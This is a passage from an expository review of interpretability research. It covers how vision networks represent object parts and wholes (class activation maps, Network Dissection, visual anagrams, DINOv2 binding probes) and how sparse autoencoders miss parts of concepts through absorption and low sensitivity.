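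The network's filters tended to be best at detecting the parts it depended on most, with a correlation of 0.65. This fits the idea that training favours the most useful parts, but size may explain most of the correlation. Blacking out a torso hides much of the animal, and a large part is also easier to detect. The size of a part had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's dependence on it and 0.7 with how well the filters detected it. If these relationships are roughly linear, the three figures imply a correlation of only about 0.1 among parts of equal size. Bicycle wheels and people's heads are clear exceptions to the effect of size, since they are fairly small but the filters detected them well.

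The network's task also made a difference. The best combinations had an average precision of 24.2% in the network trained to detect objects, but 18.1% in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as beaches, a task for which object parts are less useful.

Looking at filters one by one can underestimate what a layer contains. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied a deeper network, VGG-16. They grouped the joint activations of all the filters at each position into clusters and used each cluster as a detector for car landmarks such as wheels and headlights. The best clusters had an average precision of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the best single filters. A classifier trained on labelled landmarks reached 0.58 using the same network's activations. The clusters also covered most of the car's surface, so the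 layer held information about far more of the car than a few diagnostic parts.

### Which regions a classifier uses

A class activation map shows which regions of a picture raised the score for a given class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method for networks that end in a particular way. The last layer of detectors produces a grid of activations, the network pools each detector's activations over all positions, and one final set of weights turns the results into class scores. If f_k(x, y) is the activation of detector k at position (x, y), and w_k^c is that detector's weight for class c, the map is:

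M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

The map's values add up to the class score, so each value is the exact contribution of one position. To locate the object, Zhou and colleagues kept the positions where the map exceeded 20% of its highest value and drew a box around the largest connected region.

Suppose a wheel detector and a window detector both respond to a car with an activation of 4, each at its own position. The weight for "car" is 2 on the wheel detector and 0.25 on the window detector, so the map's value is 8 at the wheel and 1 at the window. The cut-off is 1.6, so the box leaves out the window, although the network detected it as strongly as the wheel. The map shows what the classifier uses, which may be much less than the network contains.

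The maps often highlight one distinctive part of an object. Zhou and colleagues' maps highlighted the heads of dogs and hens. *Online Refinement of Low-level Feature Based Activation Map* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2021) shows photographs of birds in which the map covers little more than the head. The networks in that paper were trained to distinguish 200 kinds of bird, and a part that all birds share, such as a wing, may help little with this unless its markings differ. The maps might highlight the head less if a network only had to distinguish birds from cars.

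A bright patch over the head also doesn't establish that the classifier depends on the head. Each position in the last layer receives information from a wide area of the photograph, so a detector that is active at the head may also be responding to the neck or body. To confirm that the classifier does depend on the head, a researcher has to hide the head and see how the score changes.

Zhou and colleagues argued that a network learns to use more of an object if it averages its activations over all positions instead of taking only the highest value. Every additional part the network detects raises the average, whereas one strong part is enough to produce a high maximum. The effect was small. A version of GoogLeNet failed to name and locate the object in 56.4% of photographs when it used the average, compared with 57.8% when it used the maximum.

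Other researchers have tried to make networks use more of the object by erasing parts of it during training. This counteracts gradient starvation, because a network has to use other evidence when a bird's head is missing. Some methods hide random squares, while others remove the region with the strongest activations. Xie and colleagues point out that random squares may fall on the background, and removing everything above a threshold can remove the whole bird. Their method draws a rectangle of random size around the strongest point and erases about half of the highly active pixels inside it, so some of the head always remains.

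*MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) compared several erasing methods with plain class activation maps. The figures below show how often the box from the map matched the true box, meaning that their overlap was more than half of the total area they covered. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Training method | VGG-16, ImageNet | VGG-16, birds | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, birds |
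|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasing | 61.1% | 71.1% | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| Hide random squares | 61.8% | 76.3% | 63.2% | 78.1% |
| Drop the strongest region | 60.8% | 75.7% | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| Second classifier that cannot use the first one's strongest region | 60.3% | 72.3% | 61.7% | 72.7% |

Erasing improved the results for birds by up to about five percentage points, but it made little difference on ImageNet and sometimes did harm. One reason is that many maps cover too much of the image rather than too little, and erasing the strongest region does nothing to correct that. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars found that maps from MobileNet, a small network for phones, could spread over the background or even the whole image, and that ResNet-50 had a similar weakness. They suspect that part of the problem comes from a common modification that gives the map a finer grid. The idea that a classifier relies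 only on the bird's head is therefore true of some networks and datasets, but not all.

Their method changed how the network weighted its detectors. Ordinary classification training shaped the detectors, while two additional objectives adjusted only the final weights, one to make the map cover more of the object and the other to make it cover less of the background. With VGG-16, the share of birds located correctly rose from 71.1% to 83.9%. This suggests that the detectors carried information about the rest of the bird that the original weights had made little use of, although the two kinds of training alternated, so the new weights could have influenced the detectors indirectly.

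### Units named after objects

Class activation maps start from a category and show where the evidence for it lies. Network Dissection starts from a single unit and looks for the best name for it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of positions in the whole collection where it was most active. They then compared these positions with the labelled area for each concept:

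overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

The unit took the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided this was above 0.04.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, which kept all the information in the layer. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, but a layer can hold the same information with far fewer units that match a concept.

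*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and ski resorts. The 512 units in its last layer of filters matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. The later layer therefore matched more kinds of object, although the network was trained without object labels. One unit matched aeroplanes with an overlap of only 9%, but a threshold on its highest activation could separate photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

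Freiesleben finds this kind of evidence unimpressive. Even the best examples in the 2017 study had an overlap of only about 30%, and he notes that the study gives no reason why an overlap of 4% should be enough to name a unit. In one network, up to 37 different units matched "aeroplane", which makes it hard to say that any one of them represents the concept.

A low overlap is hard to interpret, however, because the method marks a fixed share of positions for each unit, which was the top 1% in the 2020 study. If aeroplanes covered 0.1% of the images, even a unit that was always most active on aeroplanes could not score above 10%, because nine-tenths of its marked area would lie elsewhere. The same limit would apply to an object that covered 10% of the images, because the unit could mark only a tenth of it.

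A fragment feature would also produce low overlap. If a unit fires only on one part of every car, and that part takes up a tenth of the car's area, the unit's overlap with "car" is 0.1, more than twice the threshold. If the collection has no label for that part, the unit will count as a car detector. The aeroplane unit's good performance on photographs doesn't rule this out, because a detector for tails or wings could also have separated aeroplanes from other objects. To tell whether the unit detects whole aeroplanes or only those parts, researchers would have to test it on aeroplanes with the parts hidden.

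Freiesleben also asks whether removing a unit takes away the concept's role in the network. Bau, Zhu and colleagues partly answer this. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing them reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and silencing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Silencing the other 492 units instead left accuracy at 77.7%. The pattern was similar across all 365 kinds of scene.

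These units matter for recognising scenes, but the experiment does not show that the "snow" unit functions as a concept of snow. That would require evidence that silencing the unit impairs other judgements that depend on snow, without impairing those that do not.

A unit's role is easier to see in a network that generates pictures, because changing the unit changes the picture. In a network that drew churches and their surroundings, silencing 20 units for trees removed more than half of the tree area and revealed plausible parts of buildings behind the trees. Activating 20 units for doors at a chosen spot added a door if the spot was on a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. The later layers evidently combined the door signal with information about its surroundings.

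### Recognition without arrangement

An image classifier may not need information about how an object's parts are arranged, such as the position of a car's wheels below its windows. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, which classify a photograph by adding up the evidence from small patches, regardless of where each patch appears. The name refers to a bag of pieces, which have no order. The patches are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the area.

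BagNets nevertheless recognise many ordinary photographs. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) gives their accuracy on ImageNet as 41%, 55% and 61% for the three patch sizes, compared with 0.1% for guessing among its 1,000 categories. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet using local evidence alone, so a good score is poor evidence that it represents how the parts of an object fit together. Other networks may use arrangement as well as local evidence.

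Researchers have usually tested other networks with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while ResNet-50, a widely used network, classifies by texture in 70–80% of cases. Doshi and colleagues point out that this score is relative, so a network that becomes worse at recognising textures will appear to have become better at recognising shapes. They therefore designed a test that keeps the local details the same and changes only their arrangement.

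### Two animals from the same pieces

The new test uses visual anagrams. Each is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Doshi and colleagues made them with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in small steps. At each step, they used the model to compute one change to make the picture look more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then combined the two. The finished set contains 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal.

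A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it identifies both animals correctly. Requiring both is essential because a network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures. It could reach 50% accuracy on single pictures, but its Configural Shape Score would be 0. Random guessing among nine animals gets both right in about 1.2% of pairs.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, many of them vision transformers. A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of patches and uses a process called attention to update each patch with information from the others. These were some of the results:

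| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | From labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | From labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | By matching pictures to captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From unlabelled pictures | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the ViT-B/16 identified both animals in only 17 of the 72 pairs, while the SigLIP model did so in 56. The best models approached the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. All three BagNets scored 5.5% or less, which suggests that a network cannot do well just by detecting small details where the pieces join.

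The comparison does not show which aspect of SigLIP's training explains its result. SigLIP learned from captions and from different data, and it classified the anagrams by comparing them with category names, while the ViT-B/16 had learned its categories from labels. However, DINOv2 and models trained with captions filled the top of the ranking, so the result does not depend on one unusual network. Three techniques that make networks favour shape over texture, including training on pictures with altered textures, raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all.

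To find out how the successful models did it, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, which divides each picture into 256 patches. A piece of the anagram is roughly four patches wide. One layer at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it. In a second condition, they let it receive information only from patches further away. A separate element that summarises the whole picture could still draw on every patch.

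The score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers, when patches could use only their neighbours, but it hardly changed when they could use only distant patches. The model seems to relate distant pieces of the picture to each other mainly in its middle layers, while the early and late layers depend less on these connections.

The two conditions are not equally severe, though. When limited to two steps, a patch can access at most 13 of the 256 patches, while in the reverse condition it loses only those 13. The score could therefore have fallen partly because of how much information the model lost, rather than how far away that information was. The supervised ViT-B/16 is a partial control. Restricting it to nearby patches changed its summary of the picture less than it changed DINOv2's, so losing most of the patches does not disrupt every model equally.

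Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on attention, so it could include other kinds of network. They measured how similar a model's activations were for pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and for pictures with different pieces but the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring model trained with captions, activations were more similar for pictures with the same pieces. This began to change after the midpoint, and by the last layers only showing the same animal made the activations more similar. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, the pieces mattered more than the animal throughout.

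A high Configural Shape Score rules out that a network recognises these animals only from the pieces present, but it does not establish that the network represents the whole animal. Suppose the wolf's eyes, ears and snout form a head in one arrangement and lie scattered in the other. A network could then identify the wolf by detecting only its head, and could identify the elephant in a similar way. Such features would be configural because they depend on how the eyes and snout fit together, but they would still be fragment features that ignore the rest of the body.

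The test also provides little evidence about coverage. Its pictures show each animal clearly against a plain background, so a network could do well and still fail to recognise a turtle that has withdrawn into its shell. The test also measures the whole network's answers, which may depend on many features. As with the face cells in monkeys, sensitivity to arrangement in the whole system does not mean that any single unit has it.

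### Parts and objects in DINOv2 and later models

DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images by producing consistent activations for altered versions of the same image. Its activations contain information about parts as well as objects. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) explain in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* that clustering the activations of models in the DINO family can divide an object into meaningful parts without further training. However, the boundaries between these parts are blurred, because an image patch on a boundary contains some of both parts. In a sample of more than 26,000 patches, those on boundaries were harder to assign to a part.

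Detecting parts is different from representing which parts belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to predict from the activations of two image patches whether both lay on the same object. A linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, so it cannot properly test whether the patches match. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies one patch's activations by the other's.

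The quadratic probe's best accuracy, on one version of DINOv2, was 90.2%. Always answering "different objects" would have been right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The quadratic probe also did better than one that classified each patch and then compared the categories. This suggests that the activations distinguish individual objects, such as two identical cars, as well as kinds of object. Removing the information the probe used made the model worse at other tasks, so the model was probably using it too.

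Other models were less accurate. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 84.2%, CLIP, which learned from captions, scored 82.9%, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches, scored only 76.3%. MAE's result counts against the idea that filling in missing regions encourages a model to represent whole objects. Perhaps a model can often complete a patch from the surrounding colours and textures, without working out where one object ends and another begins.

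A high average can also hide how local this information is. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the probe is less likely to group two patches of the same object the further apart they are. This drop happens over the same distance whatever the object's size, so the probe does worse on large objects. For example, it would be more likely to group a bus's front wheel with the door beside it than with the rear window. The probability does not fall to zero, because a weaker part of the signal follows the object's category and works at any distance. That part also makes the probe more likely to wrongly group two separate cars than a car and a dog. The grouping still works when something covers part of the object.

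These probes show what information a model contains, but not how that information naturally divides into features. To look for such features, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a large version of DINOv2. It found that at layer 24 of 40, most latents responded either to a single category or to many unrelated ones. Later layers had more latents that covered a natural group of categories, such as one that responded to both orcas and grey whales.

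Some concepts may take up several directions, in which case a latent that stands for only one of them could miss some of the concept's variation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a dictionary whose entries are small groups of directions. In DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, these groups matched individual categories more closely than single directions did and tended to be active over connected regions of the image.

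Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and examined which latents different tasks used. The 50 latents most important for separating objects from their surroundings all responded to edges and outlines. The latents most important for naming objects typically included some for the object or its parts, along with a kind the researchers call "Elsewhere" latents.

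An "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits is active over most of a picture that contains a rabbit, but not on the rabbit itself. If researchers hide the rabbit, the latent stops firing, even though the places where it was active have not changed. Someone who saw only a map of its activations would probably label it a background feature, such as grass. Hiding different areas of the picture reveals that it responds to the rabbit.

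## Gaps in the features that sparse autoencoders find

A latent may fail to fire on some inputs that fit its name, even when the name fits everything it does fire on. Researchers have studied these gaps mostly in language models, using concepts whose instances are easy to list, such as words that begin with S. One kind of gap, absorption, results directly from how they train sparse autoencoders.

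### How the training loss creates gaps

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activations h into latent activations z, and a decoder, which uses z to build an approximation ĥ. In the standard version, z = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activation of the latents. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents. In both cases, training favours accurate reconstructions that use few latents. The loss does not reward a latent for firing on every instance of a concept.

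Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, why this causes trouble whenever one concept implies another, as "India" implies "Asia". Suppose a language model represents every Asian country with a direction a, and India with an additional direction i. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If we ignore everything else that distinguishes countries, Japan gives h = a and India gives h = a + i.

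A researcher would want one latent for Asia and one for India, and would want both to fire on India. But if the India latent's decoder direction is a + i, where a is the Asia direction and i is the India direction, it can rebuild India's activations by itself. To avoid firing on India, the Asia latent then only has to read a − i instead of a, which gives 1 for Japan and 1 − 1 = 0 for India.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
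|---|---|---|
| Active on Japan | Asia | Asia |
| Active on India | Asia and India | India only |
| Reconstruction of India | a + i | a + i |
| Total activation on India | 2 | 1 |

In an invented text with 1,000 mentions of countries, 100 are of Asian countries, including 20 of India. When absorption stops the Asia latent from firing on India, the total activation of the Asia and India latents falls from 120 to 100, with no loss of accuracy. The Asia latent's recall drops to 80%, but its precision stays at 100%. Someone who looked only at where it fires would see Japan, Vietnam and Nepal, and would have no reason to doubt its label.

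Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1. The India latent then has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) to produce a + i, which is still less than 2.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, which named the problem, prove a more general result. They let the specific latent take over a fraction δ of the general direction, where δ = 0 means no absorption and δ = 1 means full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, while the average total activation is

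p(both)(2 − δ) + p(general only)

Here p(both) is the chance that both features are present, and p(general only) is the chance that only the general one is. The total falls steadily as δ rises, so the loss is lowest at full absorption. The proof compares only solutions of this form and does not show that training will find them.

Small experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can leave gaps in the features they find. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

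Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It could also affect parts of objects. A wheel implies a car less reliably than India implies Asia, but a "wheel" latent that included some of the "car" direction would still reduce total activation on most images with wheels. It would also cause errors on images of bicycles.

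### Splitting and other ways to save latents

Feature splitting is a different process, where a general latent in a small dictionary splits into several specific ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general.

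Splitting is often easy to handle. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, so a researcher who wants to detect all such words can check whether either fires. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and seems to work, while the words it misses are scattered among latents for individual words.

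Absorption can also lead to splitting. If every Asian country had its own latent, each could include the Asia direction, and the Asia latent would never need to fire.

Sparsity can also favour conjunction features. Martin-Linares and Ling note that if red things in a dataset are often triangles, an SAE can use one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The combined latent will then miss red squares.

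A strong enough penalty can remove the specific latents instead of the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, confusingly also call this absorption. In their example, "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. Their penalty adds λ for each active latent, so when k specific concepts are active at once, replacing their latents with a single general one lowers the penalty by λ(k − 1) but loses detail. If α measures how far each concept differs from the shared direction, the general latent gives a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested.

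### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using the first letters of words, because each word has one correct answer that anyone can check. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. They gave the model the first letters of a few words and asked it for the first letter of another, such as "dog".

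For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They also found the letter's latent, the one whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE's letter latents matched the probes' average F1 score. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to be precise but miss many words, while in those with many, they tended to miss fewer words but fire on more of the wrong ones.

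One latent in the model's third layer seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead.

This second latent's direction was only slightly aligned with the S probe, about a fifth as much as the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers silenced it, the model's preference for the correct letter changed far more than when they silenced any other latent. When they removed the part of its direction that lay along the S probe, silencing what was left had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter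 S that the SAE had stored in its latent for "short".

Chanin and colleagues used this to define an absorption rate, the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. A word counted as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter activated, and a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

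Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. As the example of India and Asia suggests, a larger SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can take over part of a general one, and a tighter limit on how many can be active favors this.

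These rates are probably too low because they leave out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several other latents share the missing information. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

### How SAEBench scores absorption

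Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure to include these cases. Instead of silencing latents and watching the model's answer, they calculate how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If M is the contribution of the main latents for a letter and A is the contribution of the other latents that make up for what is missing, a word's absorption score is

A / (A + M)

The score is 0 if the main latents account for everything the probe detects. The SAE's overall score is the average over the test words that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.

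*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten words that start with S. The main latent fires on seven, and other latents cover the remaining three, so recall is 70% and absorption is 30%. If the main latent instead fires weakly on one of those three, supplying 60% of the S direction while other latents supply 40%, recall rises to 80% and absorption falls to (1 + 1 + 0.4)/10, or 24%.

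Coverage can be poor even when the absorption score is low. If no other latent made up for the three missing words, recall would still be 70%, but their absorption scores would be 0. The score measures how much of a concept has moved to other latents, so it does not count anything the SAE has lost altogether.

The score may also be too high in some cases, because in SAEBench's published settings any latent with a positive contribution along the probe's direction can count towards A, however weakly it aligns with the probe. Many small, accidental overlaps could therefore add up. Chanin and colleagues' measure is stricter because the absorbing latent must also affect what the model does.

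### How often latents fire on similar texts

First letters are only one kind of concept, and an SAE may have a million latents for which nobody has a list of correct answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that doesn't require one. They collected 15 short texts on which a latent fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the properties those 15 had in common. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

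They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of what the latent was supposed to represent. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. Leaving out the descriptions also means that a bad one cannot cause a low score.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the latents they tested scored well. They also scored each one's interpretability, meaning how well a language model can use a description of the latent to predict where it fires. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had 0.2 or less. A latent can therefore seem easy to understand but fail to fire on most of the texts that resemble its own examples.

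Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one latent. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may fire more often than their scores suggest. But it would score 0.2 or less under 0.01% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

A more serious worry is that the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote may not have been similar to the original examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators a latent's original examples and one more text, and asked how closely that text was related to the examples. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, did not know where the text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the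 62 as unrelated. The sample is small, but it suggests that in most of the failures the latent should have activated.

Eight of the highly interpretable latents, however, had a sensitivity of 0. For three of them, this may be because the new texts began with the words that should have activated the latent, leaving no earlier context.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fired, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they took from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues had found that interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size, so larger dictionaries tend to have latents that are easier to describe but fire less reliably.

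These averages cover only the latents that passed two filters. A latent had to fire often enough to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and it had to fire again on at least 90% of those examples after the researchers shortened each to about 20 tokens. In Gemma Scope, the filters excluded 51% of latents in the smallest dictionaries and 79% in the largest. The 1,347 highly interpretable latents were among the 2,061 that passed the filters, out of an initial sample of 10,000.

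The second filter was reasonable because a latent hasn't failed if it doesn't activate on a short text from which the researchers have cut a sentence it depends on. But the filters tend to keep common latents that respond to simple, local patterns. Tian and colleagues report that, across 112 smaller SAEs, filtering raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The excluded latents may be no worse than the others in their proper context, but the results provide no evidence about them.

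Sensitivity also differs from coverage, because the new texts are modeled on inputs on which the latent already fires. A latent that fired on every white lie but on no other lie could have a sensitivity of 1. The test would detect unreliability only if the latent missed some white lies. An "S" latent that missed one word in 20 would score about 0.95, even if it missed the same words every time.

### Whether the gap is in the model or the tool

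When a concept's latent does not activate on an input, the model may not represent the concept there, or the SAE may have stored the information elsewhere. For first letters, the evidence strongly favours the second explanation.

The probe can still detect the letter S in "short". It could not have done this merely by memorising words, because the researchers tested it on words it had not seen in training. The silencing experiment shows that the model also uses this information. In the experiments with artificial activations, the general feature was present because the researchers had put it there, yet the SAE's general latent did not fire.

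The shape of the concept does not fully explain these gaps either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one standard latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can put all of the concept's instances on one side. Some concepts have no such boundary, so training cannot give them a perfect latent. But a linear probe also uses a flat boundary, and the letter probes did better than the letter latents, so better boundaries existed that the SAEs did not find.

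For latents in general, it is less clear whether the gaps come from the model or the SAE. Tian and colleagues did not train probes for the concepts their latents seemed to represent. When a latent failed to fire on a similar text, the model might have represented the text differently, or the SAE might have used another latent.

A deeper objection is that saying an SAE has missed part of a feature seems to assume that the model has a correct set of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. Comparing SAEs of different sizes, they found that smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that latents in large SAEs often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. Chanin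 and colleagues describe a similar result in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

If so, there may be no fact about whether "Einstein" is one feature or several. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, unless researchers find a better way to identify basic units. Martin-Linares and Ling add that the latents often change from one training run to another, which would be odd if each run were finding the same basic units.

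*A Geometric View* goes further and treats the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept in its own right. On this account, "starts with S, except for *short*" is a valid concept that people have no word for, so the mismatch is between the latent and human vocabulary.

As in image networks, one concept may take up several directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the months of the year in a ring. Moving its activations around the ring changes which month it predicts. A ring lies in a plane, so describing a point on it takes two coordinates, and a latent supplies only one.

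An SAE can approximate a ring by using many latents, each covering a small section. If activations can be positive or negative but only one latent can fire at a time, reaching every point on a ring to within 10% of its radius takes 16 evenly spaced directions, and halving the error takes 32. If two latents can fire together, two directions are enough to reach every point exactly. A standard SAE for Mistral-7B spread the months over many latents, and 12 of them made the largest contributions.

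These arguments are good reasons not to treat an SAE's latents as a list of the model's true features, but the S latent is still a problem. We know which words start with S, so we can check whether a latent activates on all of them, even if the model has no unique set of features. If a researcher labels a latent "starts with S" and relies on that label, the words the latent misses are errors.

The objection is stronger for a concept such as deception. People disagree about its boundaries, no one has a complete list of instances, and a model might handle different kinds of deception by separate mechanisms, as Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest. If a "deception" latent fired on only one kind, the gap could reflect how the model is organised. A probe trained on many kinds might succeed by combining mechanisms that the model never combines.

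### Attempts to reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training loss so that general latents must still represent their concepts when more specific latents also apply. Training orders the latents and makes several reconstructions, one from only the first few latents, another from a larger group that includes them, and so on. The loss is the sum of the errors of these reconstructions.

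Suppose the smallest group includes the Asia latent but not the India latent. If the Asia latent does not fire on India, this group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, the error is 1. This adds a penalty for not firing that the standard loss lacks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a test with artificial features, a standard SAE's general latent did not fire when a specific feature was active, while the Matryoshka version avoided this.

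Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, especially when between 40 and 200 latents were active at a time. Absorption got worse in larger dictionaries for every other type, but only slightly worse for Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the model's activations somewhat less accurately. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka latents still fell as dictionaries grew. Absorption is only one cause of missed inputs, and reducing it may leave the others in place.

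Martin-Linares and Ling tried to improve on this by keeping the most useful latents from one training run to the next. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived repeated selection. Matryoshka SAEs built around these latents had less absorption than ordinary ones, but their interpretability scores fell sharply when very few latents could be active.

Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single directions with groups of up to six, so that one group could represent a whole ring. Their SAE limits how many groups can be active but does not penalise using several directions within a group. They compared it with three other types of SAE, including Matryoshka, on activations from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The table gives the best result from those three for each measure.

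| Measure | Groups of directions | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| First letters: words with full absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Ten families of concepts: average absorption | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The families included weekdays, countries, colours and animals. In the test of identifying members, a classifier used either one group or up to six ordinary latents to determine, for example, which weekday a text mentioned. On Mistral-7B, full absorption of first letters fell from 17.0% with an earlier standard SAE to 4.4%.

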